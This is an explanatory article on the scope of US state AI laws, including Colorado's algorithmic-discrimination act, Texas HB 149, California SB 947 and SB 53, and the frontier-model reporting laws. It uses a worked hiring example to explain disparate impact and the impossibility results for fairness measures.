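# The scope of AI safety legislation: comprehensive statutes and narrow transparency laws

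## What the scope of an AI statute means

The scope of a statute is the people, activities and harms it covers and the duties it imposes. In the United States, mostly state legislatures have decided the scope of artificial intelligence (AI) laws, and since 2024 they have tried two approaches. Broad laws require many kinds of businesses to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group through the use of an AI system. Narrower laws require the few companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Virginia's governor vetoed a broad bill in 2025, and Colorado replaced its broad law before it took effect. California, New York and Illinois have enacted narrower laws.

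A comprehensive AI statute covers many sectors and businesses and requires them to assess and prevent harm. A transparency statute mainly imposes duties to publish, notify, report or keep records. Lawyers and journalists tend to call broad laws comprehensive and narrow ones transparency-based, as though the terms were opposites. Some laws are neither, including one enacted in Texas and one in California.

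### How a bill becomes law, and how the law can change afterwards

States write most American AI law because Congress has passed no general AI statute and the Constitution lets states legislate for their residents' safety and welfare where federal law does not displace state law. Christine Chandler, a Democratic legislator in New Mexico, told Pluribus News that a federal solution would be best but that states could not wait for one (*AI regulation advocates steer around more potholes*, 2025). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed his state's AI law in June 2025. His signing statement, attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), said it was unclear what federal law might eventually be. He told state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress later barred states from enforcing AI rules.

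A member of one chamber of the legislature introduces a bill (Nebraska has one chamber, and every other state has two). Committees hear it, often amend it, and vote on whether to advance it. Then the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. For California's SB 947, a bill on the use of software to fire and discipline workers, this took eight months. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it on 2 February 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) shows that a first committee passed it by 3 votes to 1 on 8 April. The appropriations committee passed it by 5 to 2 on 14 May, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), and the full Senate by 29 to 9. The Assembly passed an amended version by 53 to 14 on 30 August. Both chambers must pass the same text, so the bill returned to the Senate, which accepted the changes by 28 to 10 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed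 it on 30 September, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). That was his last day to sign or veto bills before he leaves office, ABC News reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

A governor can veto a bill, and legislators seldom override a veto, which in California takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. McNerney's earlier attempt at the same law, SB 7, passed both chambers in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. FastDemocracy's tracker page *Employment* shows that the Senate let the veto stand in March 2026.

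The legislature can also postpone, amend or repeal a statute after the governor signs it. Many statutes take effect months or years after signing, which gives businesses time to prepare and agencies time to write rules, but also gives opponents time to lobby. Governors sometimes ask for changes themselves. Micheli (2025) explains in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that a governor's signing message is not binding but may request follow-up legislation. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed his state's discrimination law in 2024 "with reservations", as Pluribus News reported, and called on legislators to improve it. They postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026.

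The state attorney general usually brings cases under an AI statute, and can investigate a company and ask a court for a civil penalty (money paid to the state) or an injunction (an order to stop). Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue as well. Whether a statute includes one matters because an attorney general's office has limited staff and picks its cases, whereas any injured person with a lawyer can start a private suit. Many AI bills also give companies a cure period, a set number of days to fix a violation before the state may sue.

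### Developers, deployers and frontier models

AI statutes commonly distinguish between the developer, the business that builds an AI system, and the deployer, the business that uses it on people. If a software firm writes a program that scores job applications and a hospital chain uses it to shortlist nurses, the software firm is the developer and the hospital chain is the deployer. Under the broad laws, the duties protect the nurses who apply. Legislators separate the two roles because only the developer knows what data went into the program, and only the deployer knows how much weight its managers give the score. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both developer and deployer.

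Laws about catastrophic risk (mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model) mostly apply to the developers of frontier models, not to deployers. These statutes usually define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training adjusts a model to fit large quantities of data, and training compute is the number of operations (additions and multiplications) this takes.

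The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. If eight billion people each did one sum a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. A cluster of 25,000 specialised chips, each running at 40 percent of its maximum 10^15 operations a second, would need just under four months. Only companies that can pay for such a cluster can exceed the threshold, so it applies to a small group of companies without naming them.

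Compute has a large advantage as a legal test because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods can give a smaller model the abilities of a larger, older one, and a compute threshold in a statute stays the same until the legislature or an agency changes it.

### Six questions and two axes

Anyone who wants to know the scope of an AI statute can put six questions to its text:

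1. Which actors does it cover: developers, deployers or both, and only those above some size?
2. Which systems or uses? The broad laws typically cover systems that help to make a consequential decision, meaning one that materially affects someone's access to work, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care or public services.
3. Which harms does it address?
4. Which duties does it impose? A disclosure duty is a duty to give information to the public, a regulator, a customer or an affected person. A conduct duty is a duty to act or refrain from acting in a certain way, such as taking reasonable care to prevent a harm.
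5. Who enforces it?
6. What is the penalty?

The answers on actors, uses and harms together give the breadth of a statute. The answer on duties gives its depth, which is how much the statute demands of those it covers, from publishing a notice up to stopping some practice altogether. Enforcement and penalties determine what a breach is likely to cost, and it is tempting to count them as part of depth, but they do not track it at all closely. Texas HB 149 demands little of most companies and carries penalties of up to 200,000 dollars for a violation that the company cannot cure. California's SB 947 bans a common management shortcut outright, for a civil penalty of 500 dollars. (The 500 dollars is per violation, so a large employer that gets it wrong systematically could owe far more.)

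A legislature can set breadth and depth independently, and all four combinations of high and low exist.

| | Deep | Light |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024): developers and deployers in many sectors must take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Texas HB 149 (2025): almost anyone developing or deploying AI in the state must not do so with intent to discriminate |
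| **Narrow** | California SB 947 (2026): employers must not fire or discipline a worker solely on a system's output | California SB 53 (2025): frontier developers must publish safety plans and report incidents |

The Colorado law is the standard example of a comprehensive statute, and SB 53 is the standard example of a transparency statute. Few people dispute these classifications, but classifying the Texas law and SB 947 requires some argument.

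### Texas: one title, two bills

Texas legislators gave the title "Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act" to two very different bills within three months. A 2024 draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment. Its successor, *H.B. No. 1709* by the Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione, proposed a law modeled on Colorado's and reached the legislature on 23 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

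HB 1709 covered "high-risk" systems, defined as those that were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It listed thirteen categories of these decisions, including parole, school enrolment, jobs, utilities, insurance and voting. The bill would have required developers, distributors and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Developers would have had to give each deployer a written report on the system's limits, training data and known risks. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment, a documented review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. Consumers would have been notified that a system might decide something important about them, and could have appealed a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental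 rights. A company that knew its system did not comply would have had to withdraw it or stop using it.

The bill exempted businesses that counted as small under federal definitions. It treated a system as a "substantial factor" only if it weighed more heavily than any other factor in the decision, so a score that carried less weight than a manager's opinion would not have qualified. Despite these limits, opponents attacked the bill as California- or EU-style legislation at odds with the state's pro-business reputation, according to Pluribus News. Capriglione answered that he wanted Texas to be "a hub for responsible technological advancement".

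On 14 March 2025 he filed a replacement, HB 149. The House passed it in April, the legislature adopted it on 1 June, Abbott signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Within two weeks of the filing, National Law Review's *US State AI Legislation* (2025) reported the main change, which was that a ban on systems built or used with intent to discriminate had replaced the concept of algorithmic discrimination. The enacted text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* also states that a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to show such intent. A disparate impact is the disadvantage that a seemingly neutral practice causes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

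Amazon's experience with automated hiring shows what turns on that sentence. The company gave up on a hiring tool in 2015 after finding that it shut women out of the pool of acceptable candidates, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) recounts. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that anyone at Amazon wanted the result. Under HB 1709 a company using such a tool would have had to look for the problem once a year and take reasonable care to prevent it. Under HB 149 the same company has no duty to look, and if the problem surfaces by itself, the skewed results alone do not prove a violation. (Federal employment law may still reach the case. The Texas law leaves that protection where it was and adds nothing to it.)

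The rest of HB 149 follows the same design. No one may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, or with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights. The bill drops HB 1709's annual assessments, developer's report and right to appeal. Government agencies and health care providers who use AI in treatment must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, but other private businesses do not have to. HB 149 prohibits only government from social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics, whereas HB 1709 prohibited everyone from doing it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, except that licensing agencies may add sanctions once a violation is established. Individuals cannot sue, and the cure period has grown from thirty days to sixty.

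The main duties in HB 149 are conduct duties in form, since they prohibit acts rather than require paperwork, except for the disclosure notices that government agencies and health care providers must give. The law is nonetheless light, because depth is better measured by what a covered company must newly do. A Texas retailer with no intent to discriminate can comply with the discrimination section by carrying on as before, and a retailer with that intent was mostly breaking civil rights law already. The law still has some effect. A single consumer complaint allows the attorney general to demand a description of a system's training data, performance metrics and known limitations, and a company that finds its own violation through testing has a defence to liability, which gives careful firms some reason to test.

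HB 149 is broader than the bill it replaced. It drops the exemption for small businesses and the restriction to high-risk systems, and it applies to anyone who does business in Texas and develops or deploys AI there. Capriglione and his colleagues extended the bill to more businesses and AI systems but greatly reduced its requirements, a combination that would be hard to describe on a single scale from "comprehensive" to "narrow".

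The rewrite left some inconsistencies. In the statement of intent that the Texas Legislature published with HB 149, the sponsor justifies the bill partly by citing testimony that unchecked systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, but a test of intent misses inadvertent bias. The enacted text also still presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires anyone to use reasonable care.

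### California SB 947: a narrow law that bans something

McNerney's first bill on workplace software, SB 7, would have applied to virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. It would have protected independent contractors as well as employees, and in most cases employers would have had to give notice before using a tool (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints, he accepted that unregulated systems can harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for any business using even innocuous tools and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a system.

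Both features were absent when McNerney returned with SB 947, and the new bill was narrowed further in the Assembly. The June 2026 text still covered independent contractors, prohibited employers from predicting a worker's behaviour for use in employment decisions, and entitled workers to a copy of up to twelve months of their data. The signed text protects only employees, contains no general ban on predicting behaviour, and entitles employees to a description of their data rather than a copy.

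The remaining rules apply from 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or firing someone. The term covers any computational process that turns data into a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace human judgment, so it includes attendance trackers and productivity scores as well as newer kinds of AI. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision. The employer must also give the employee written notice that a system was the primary basis for the decision and that a human checked it. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found no other state with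 a ban on sole reliance.

The statute's weak point is the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute does not define the word and predicts litigation over it. An employer might try to avoid the rules by calling every score a secondary consideration. The drafters seem to have foreseen this, because once someone shows that a system played a part in a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The human check may also be weak. The June version called for an independent investigation, but the signed version lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, so a hurried supervisor could probably technically comply by rereading the dashboard.

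Even with these gaps, SB 947 is a deep statute because it bans an employer practice. It also requires notice, but an employer who openly told a worker that software alone had fired her would still break the law.

SB 947 covers many employers but only a narrow set of AI uses. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations, opposing the June text, complained that it targeted businesses of all sizes in every industry. The signed law does apply to every private employer in the state and to most public ones, with exceptions for some union contracts and defence work. But it might not help the drivers in an example that the Assembly committee took from a White House document. Their company fitted delivery vans with AI cameras that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses as a result. A lost bonus is not a dismissal and may well not count as discipline.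 SB 53 is narrow in the companies it covers instead. It applies to only a handful, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, but it covers any use of their models that could lead to catastrophe.

The usual labels obscure these differences. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon announced the Texas law under the title *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, and the Assembly committee described SB 947 as "a comprehensive set of requirements" on the same page where it called the bill a narrower version of SB 7. Neither measure is comprehensive in the sense that Colorado's 2024 law was. A broad measure can also include transparency requirements. HB 1709 combined its duty of care with a long list of notices. According to the National Law Review, SB 26-189, which replaced Colorado's original law, still covers ordinary businesses in many sectors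 but relies largely on disclosures, records and rights for the people affected. When a governor rejects a bill as too broad, the sponsor can cover fewer companies, cover fewer uses or impose lighter duties, and that choice determines who keeps any protection.

The main bills and their outcomes up to October 2026 are these.

| Bill | Scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Broad, deep | Governor signed, May 2024; legislature replaced it, May 2026, before it took effect |
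| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | Broad, deep | Died under a veto threat, 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Narrow, deep | Governor vetoed, September 2024 |
| Texas HB 1709 | Broad, deep | Author replaced it with HB 149, March 2025 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Broad, deep | Governor vetoed, March 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Broad, light | Governor signed, 22 June 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Narrow, light | Governor signed, September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
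| California SB 7 | Employment only, deep | Governor vetoed, 13 October 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Narrow, light | Governor signed, December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Broad, lighter than SB 24-205 | Governor signed, May 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Several narrow parts in one act | Enacted, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Narrow, light, with audits from 2028 | Governor signed, July 2026 |
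| California SB 947 | Narrow, deep | Governor signed, 30 September 2026; takes effect 1 July 2027 |

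## What a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination asks for

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) shows what a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination involves. The bill never took effect, but the legislature enacted it with definitions, paperwork requirements and defences. The argument over whether the duty is workable depends on some of the details in its nineteen pages.

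The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered "unlawful differential treatment or impact" based on age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status or any other classification that state or federal law protects. The word "unlawful" meant that the legislature relied on existing civil rights law to determine which disparities are acceptable, but it created a new duty to guard against violations when software is involved.

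The definition excluded private clubs, a company's tests of its own system for bias, and the use of a system solely to increase diversity by widening a pool of applicants or customers. Without the exclusion for testing, the test itself might have counted as discrimination, because a company often finds bias by running the system and seeing unequal results.

### Which systems the act covered

Like HB 1709 after it, the act applied its main duties to high-risk systems, which make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in making them. It listed eight kinds of consequential decision, including those about legal services. A decision counted if it materially affected whether a Colorado resident got something, or its cost or terms.

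Colorado's law counted a factor as substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was capable of altering the outcome. Even a factor with little weight could meet this test. If a hospital chain bought a program that scores nurses' résumés and gave the score a tenth of the weight in hiring, the score could still decide a close case, so it would have been a substantial factor in Colorado, though not under the stricter test in HB 1709. An earlier draft from the Colorado General Assembly covered any factor that assists in a decision and can alter its outcome. The enacted text added the requirement that an AI system generate the factor, and extended the term to any prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision.

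The act also listed eighteen technologies, among them calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, video games and many chatbots, that were not high-risk unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list exempted nothing, because no system was high-risk unless it was a substantial factor in such a decision. The act did exempt systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", although it did not define the phrase.

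### What developers and deployers had to do

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is the standard from negligence law, roughly what a careful business would do in the same position. A developer's duty covered only the uses it intended and contracted for, a limit that did not apply to deployers.

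Most of the act sets out steps for carrying out this duty, in the order that information passes from one company to the next. The software firm that built the résumé scorer had to give the hospital chain a statement of the scorer's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations, how the firm had evaluated it for discrimination, and how staff should and should not use it. The firm also had to supply the information the hospital chain needed to do its own assessment of the system, for instance in model cards (short standard descriptions of a model). It had to summarise on its website the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. It could leave trade secrets out of these disclosures.

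The hospital chain then needed a risk management programme that set out the people and procedures it used to find and reduce discrimination. The benchmark for the programme was the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency; the international standard ISO/IEC 42001; or an equivalent. The act allowed for the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data.

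The hospital also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within ninety days of any substantial modification to the system. The assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against it
- the categories of data going in, including any that the hospital used to customise the system, and the outputs coming out
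- the metrics used to evaluate performance, and known limitations
- what the hospital told applicants about the system
- how it monitored the system after deployment

After a modification, the hospital also had to state in its assessment whether it had used the scorer as the developer intended. It had to keep every assessment for at least three years after it last used the system.

The act gave the hospital latitude in writing the assessment. The hospital had to include only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. It had to report the metrics it used, but the act did not specify which ones, or require it to compare results across groups. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law was acceptable if it was similar in scope and effect. The attorney general could demand a copy, but the public could not get one through the state's open records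 law. A separate clause required a yearly review to ensure that the system was not causing algorithmic discrimination. That is hard to do without comparing groups in some way, but the act left the method to the hospital.

A rejected nurse would have heard from the hospital twice. Before the decision, the hospital had to tell her that it was using a high-risk system, for what purpose, and how to contact it. After the rejection it had to give her the principal reasons, including how far and in what manner the score had contributed, what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from. She could then correct any wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. (A deployer could refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's interest, for example where delay might endanger her life.)

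If the hospital discovered that the scorer had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had ninety days to notify the attorney general. The developer also had ninety days, but that period could begin earlier, when its own testing showed that a system in use was reasonably likely to have caused discrimination. It also had to warn every deployer it knew of. The hospital's duty would have been awkward to comply with because algorithmic discrimination was unlawful by definition, so the notice would have been close to a confession. A company with cautious lawyers might have taken a long time to conclude that it had "discovered" anything.

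The law softened this with an affirmative defence, a set of facts that defeats a claim if the defendant proves them. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback from users, an internal review, or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). It also had to otherwise comply with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised equivalent. A company that followed every standard could not use the defence if the attorney general found the problem first.

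Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time equivalent employees were exempt from the risk programme, the impact assessment, the yearly review and the website statement, provided they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on any suitable impact assessment the developer had given them. They still had to use reasonable care, give the notices, offer the appeal and make the ninety-day report. A dental practice with eight staff and a hiring tool it had bought would have had to explain each rejection and offer each rejected applicant an appeal. Banks and insurers already under comparable supervision counted as compliant, and the act did not apply to systems that a federal agency had approved.

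Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which treated violations as unfair trade practices. Individuals could not sue under it, but they kept any claims they had under older civil rights laws.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The phrase "unlawful differential treatment or impact" covers two theories of discrimination that American law treats separately. Both are well developed under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law that bans employment discrimination. *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, illustrates them with criminal records. Disparate treatment means treating applicants with comparable records differently because of their race. Disparate impact can arise when an employer rejects everyone with a record. Even though this rule applies equally to all applicants, it may violate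 Title VII if it disproportionately excludes applicants of one race and is not "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

Using a résumé scorer that never receives an applicant's race or sex is unlikely to be disparate treatment. But the scorer can easily have a disparate impact, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool did, because other facts in a résumé correlate with race and sex.

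Almost any selection process produces some disparity between groups, so enforcement agencies need a rule of thumb for which disparities to examine. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted one in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the version in the EEOC's 2024 regulations, an employer divides each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who are selected) by the highest group's rate. A result below four-fifths, or 80 percent, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

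Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. If an employer keeps no records and the group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing data.

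An employer may still be able to justify a procedure that fails the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer validates it, which usually means showing with evidence that it predicts or measures something important to the job. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to hiring tools that use AI.

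### One hiring tool, measured several ways

Suppose the hospital chain has 400 applicants for nursing jobs, 200 each from group A and group B. Group A has 100 qualified applicants and group B has 50. The scorer does not receive applicants' group membership. In each group, it selects 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
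| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 15 |
| All selected | 90 | 55 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 89% | 73% |

The tool is fair by one measure, because a nurse's group doesn't affect her chance of selection if she is qualified, or if she is unqualified. But the selection rate for B is 0.61 times the rate for A (27.5 divided by 45), well below four-fifths. A ward manager would also find that about one in nine of the new nurses from A is unqualified, compared with more than one in four from B, and might start to trust nurses from B less.

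The hospital can repair any one of these measures, but doing so makes another worse. To raise the selection ratio to four-fifths without selecting fewer people from A, it must select 36 percent of B, or 72 people. Only 50 people in B are qualified, so at least 22 of those selected would be unqualified, and at most 69 percent would be qualified. Alternatively, the hospital could try to make selected applicants equally likely to be qualified in both groups. If it still selects 40 qualified applicants from B, it must cut the unqualified ones from 15 to 5, so that 40 of 45, or 89 percent, are qualified. An unqualified applicant then has a one in ten chance of being selected in A and a one in thirty chance in B, and the selection ratio drops to 0.5.

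Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, showed that this is a general problem. In the terms of the hiring example, let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members whom the tool selects, and v the share of those selected who are qualified. The share of unqualified people whom the tool selects then has to be

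p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

This follows from the definitions alone. If t and v are the same in both groups but p is not, the result must differ unless the tool selects no unqualified people. The fraction p/(1 − p) is 1 in A and one third in B, which is why the result is one in ten in A and one in thirty in B.

Many tools give each person a probability and leave the decision to someone else. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three fairness conditions for such tools. Calibration requires, for example, that 70 percent of the people in each group who score 0.7 are qualified. The two balance conditions require that qualified people have the same average score in each group, and that unqualified people do too. The paper proves that all three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups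 have the same base rate, which is the share of people who are qualified.

The hospital example shows why. Let y be the average score among qualified applicants and x the average among unqualified ones. The balance conditions require each of these averages to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to the share of the group that is qualified. In group A, where half are qualified, that gives x + y = 1. In group B, where a quarter are, it gives 3x + y = 1. Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, so every unqualified applicant must score zero and every qualified applicant must score one. A second theorem in the paper shows that scores can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

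Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a defendant will be arrested again. Julia Angwin and others had argued that it was biased against Black defendants because it more often wrongly rated them as high-risk, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true, and when the groups' rearrest rates differ, no imperfect tool can have both equal calibration and equal error rates. The theorem also applies to judges and hiring managers who estimate probabilities in their heads, so replacing the software with people would not remove the conflict.

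The four-fifths rule is not one of the three conditions, and it can conflict with them. A perfect scorer would select the 100 qualified applicants from A and the 50 from B. It would satisfy all three conditions but have a selection ratio of 0.5, worse than the flawed tool's 0.61. The ratio also depends on who applies. If another hospital had 100 qualified applicants in each group, the same scorer would have a ratio of 1. The software firm therefore cannot certify in advance that its product will pass. This is a good reason to require assessments from deployers as well as documents from developers.

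A deployer also has limited information. The hospital can calculate selection rates from its records and learn how well the nurses it hired performed. It cannot easily learn how many of the nurses it rejected were qualified, because it never sees them work. The measure on which the scorer looks fairest is therefore also the hardest to check.

### The objection that the duty has no fixed content

These results support an objection to any statute like Colorado's. The hospital must prevent discriminatory impact, but an imperfect tool will look biased on at least one reasonable measure whenever base rates differ, and the act did not specify which measure to use. If the hospital leaves the tool alone, it risks a disparate impact claim based on the ratio of 0.61. If it lowers the cut-off for applicants from B because they are from B, it treats people differently by group, which the act's definition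 also covered. If the objection is right, a company cannot know beforehand what the duty requires, and the attorney general would in effect set the standard afterwards, case by case.

The Justice Department has made a related complaint about federal law. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. (Colorado's act also faced an equal protection challenge.) The department announced that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The worked example shows that this pressure can be real, because an employer whose only aim is to get from 0.61 to 0.80 has no quicker way than separate cut-offs.

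One reply is that the act required reasonable care, not a particular result. Doctors owe patients reasonable care, though no statute lists the right treatment for every illness. A hospital that had compared selection rates, looked into the cause of the gap and recorded why it kept the scorer would have had a decent answer for the attorney general, even at 0.61. If deployers complied with the section on deployers and with any rules the attorney general made, the act also gave them a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume it until the attorney general proved otherwise. The drafting is circular, because that section itself includes the duty of reasonable care. The sensible reading is that a company that had done its assessments and sent its notices would get the presumption.

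This reply is correct but incomplete. If the presumption is hard to rebut, companies can largely meet the duty by producing documents, none of which had to contain a comparison between groups. If it is easy to rebut, companies must still guess what the attorney general will consider fair. The act's text did not set out what a careful comparison looks like, but it allowed the attorney general to write rules on impact assessments and on the presumption, and those rules could have done so.

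Existing civil rights law offers a better answer, because it has long dealt with conflicting ideas of fairness without choosing one metric. With a ratio of 0.61, the hospital would have to show under the EEOC's guidelines that its scorer measures something that matters in nursing. If it does, the hospital must still consider alternatives. Suppose a second scorer is the same except that it ignores gaps in employment, and so finds 48 of the 50 qualified applicants in B instead of 40. It selects 63 people from B, 76 percent of whom are qualified, and the ratio rises to 0.70. The second scorer still fails the four-fifths rule, but it is more accurate and has a smaller adverse impact, so the hospital ought to switch.

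The same inquiry can also examine how "qualified" is defined, which the theorems leave aside. They take the 100 qualified applicants in A and the 50 in B as given, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true probability for each kind of applicant is known. In real hiring, people often disagree about these figures. If the hospital counts applicants as qualified when they resemble the nurses it hired before, the difference between 100 and 50 may reflect its past choices more than the applicants' ability to nurse. A scorer could satisfy every fairness condition while using a bad definition of "qualified", but a requirement to validate it against the actual job would expose the problem.

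The objection rules out a duty to satisfy every measure of fairness at once, but Colorado never imposed one. It has more force against the act's breadth. The EEOC's guidelines cover only employment discrimination by race, sex and ethnic group, and expressly exclude the federal statutes on age and disability. Colorado's duty covered eight kinds of decision and at least twelve characteristics. An employer can keep statistics on race and sex, but it will seldom know an applicant's religion or reproductive health, and probably should not ask. A university or legal service worried about applicants with limited English can use the guidelines as an analogy, but they contain no rule that applies to it.

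The federal standards this answer relies on are also becoming less secure. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination". On this view, employers should be liable only when the disparity strongly suggests intent. That would bring federal law much closer to the test Texas adopted. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation and binds only the EEOC. State-law claims also survive the opinion, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so a state duty could still rest on the state's own civil rights law.

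National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Those parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact and validating tests. Disparate-impact liability would remain, because it comes from Title VII itself. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the requirement to keep data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer without those data could not calculate a four-fifths ratio.

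## What frontier-model reporting laws ask for

The three state laws on frontier models require the largest developers to write down how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, publish the document and follow it. The developers decide most of what they commit to in it. The laws contain no duty of care, unlike Colorado's 2024 act, which required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination but did not settle what reasonable care involves.

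California Governor Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment she had negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the Act's original text with one close to California's.

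Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the act's yearly independent audits, which neither of the other two states requires. The three acts share long passages word for word and differ mostly in their deadlines and their rules on registration, whistleblowing and audits.

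### Who the laws cover

All three acts apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. President Biden used the same figure in Executive Order 14110 in 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks, so a program that only designs proteins would probably fall outside the acts, however much computing went into it.

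The count includes later training, so a developer cannot avoid the acts by splitting the work into stages. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then refines it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the acts apply. Coverage begins when training begins, so a company may have to report incidents involving a model it has not released.

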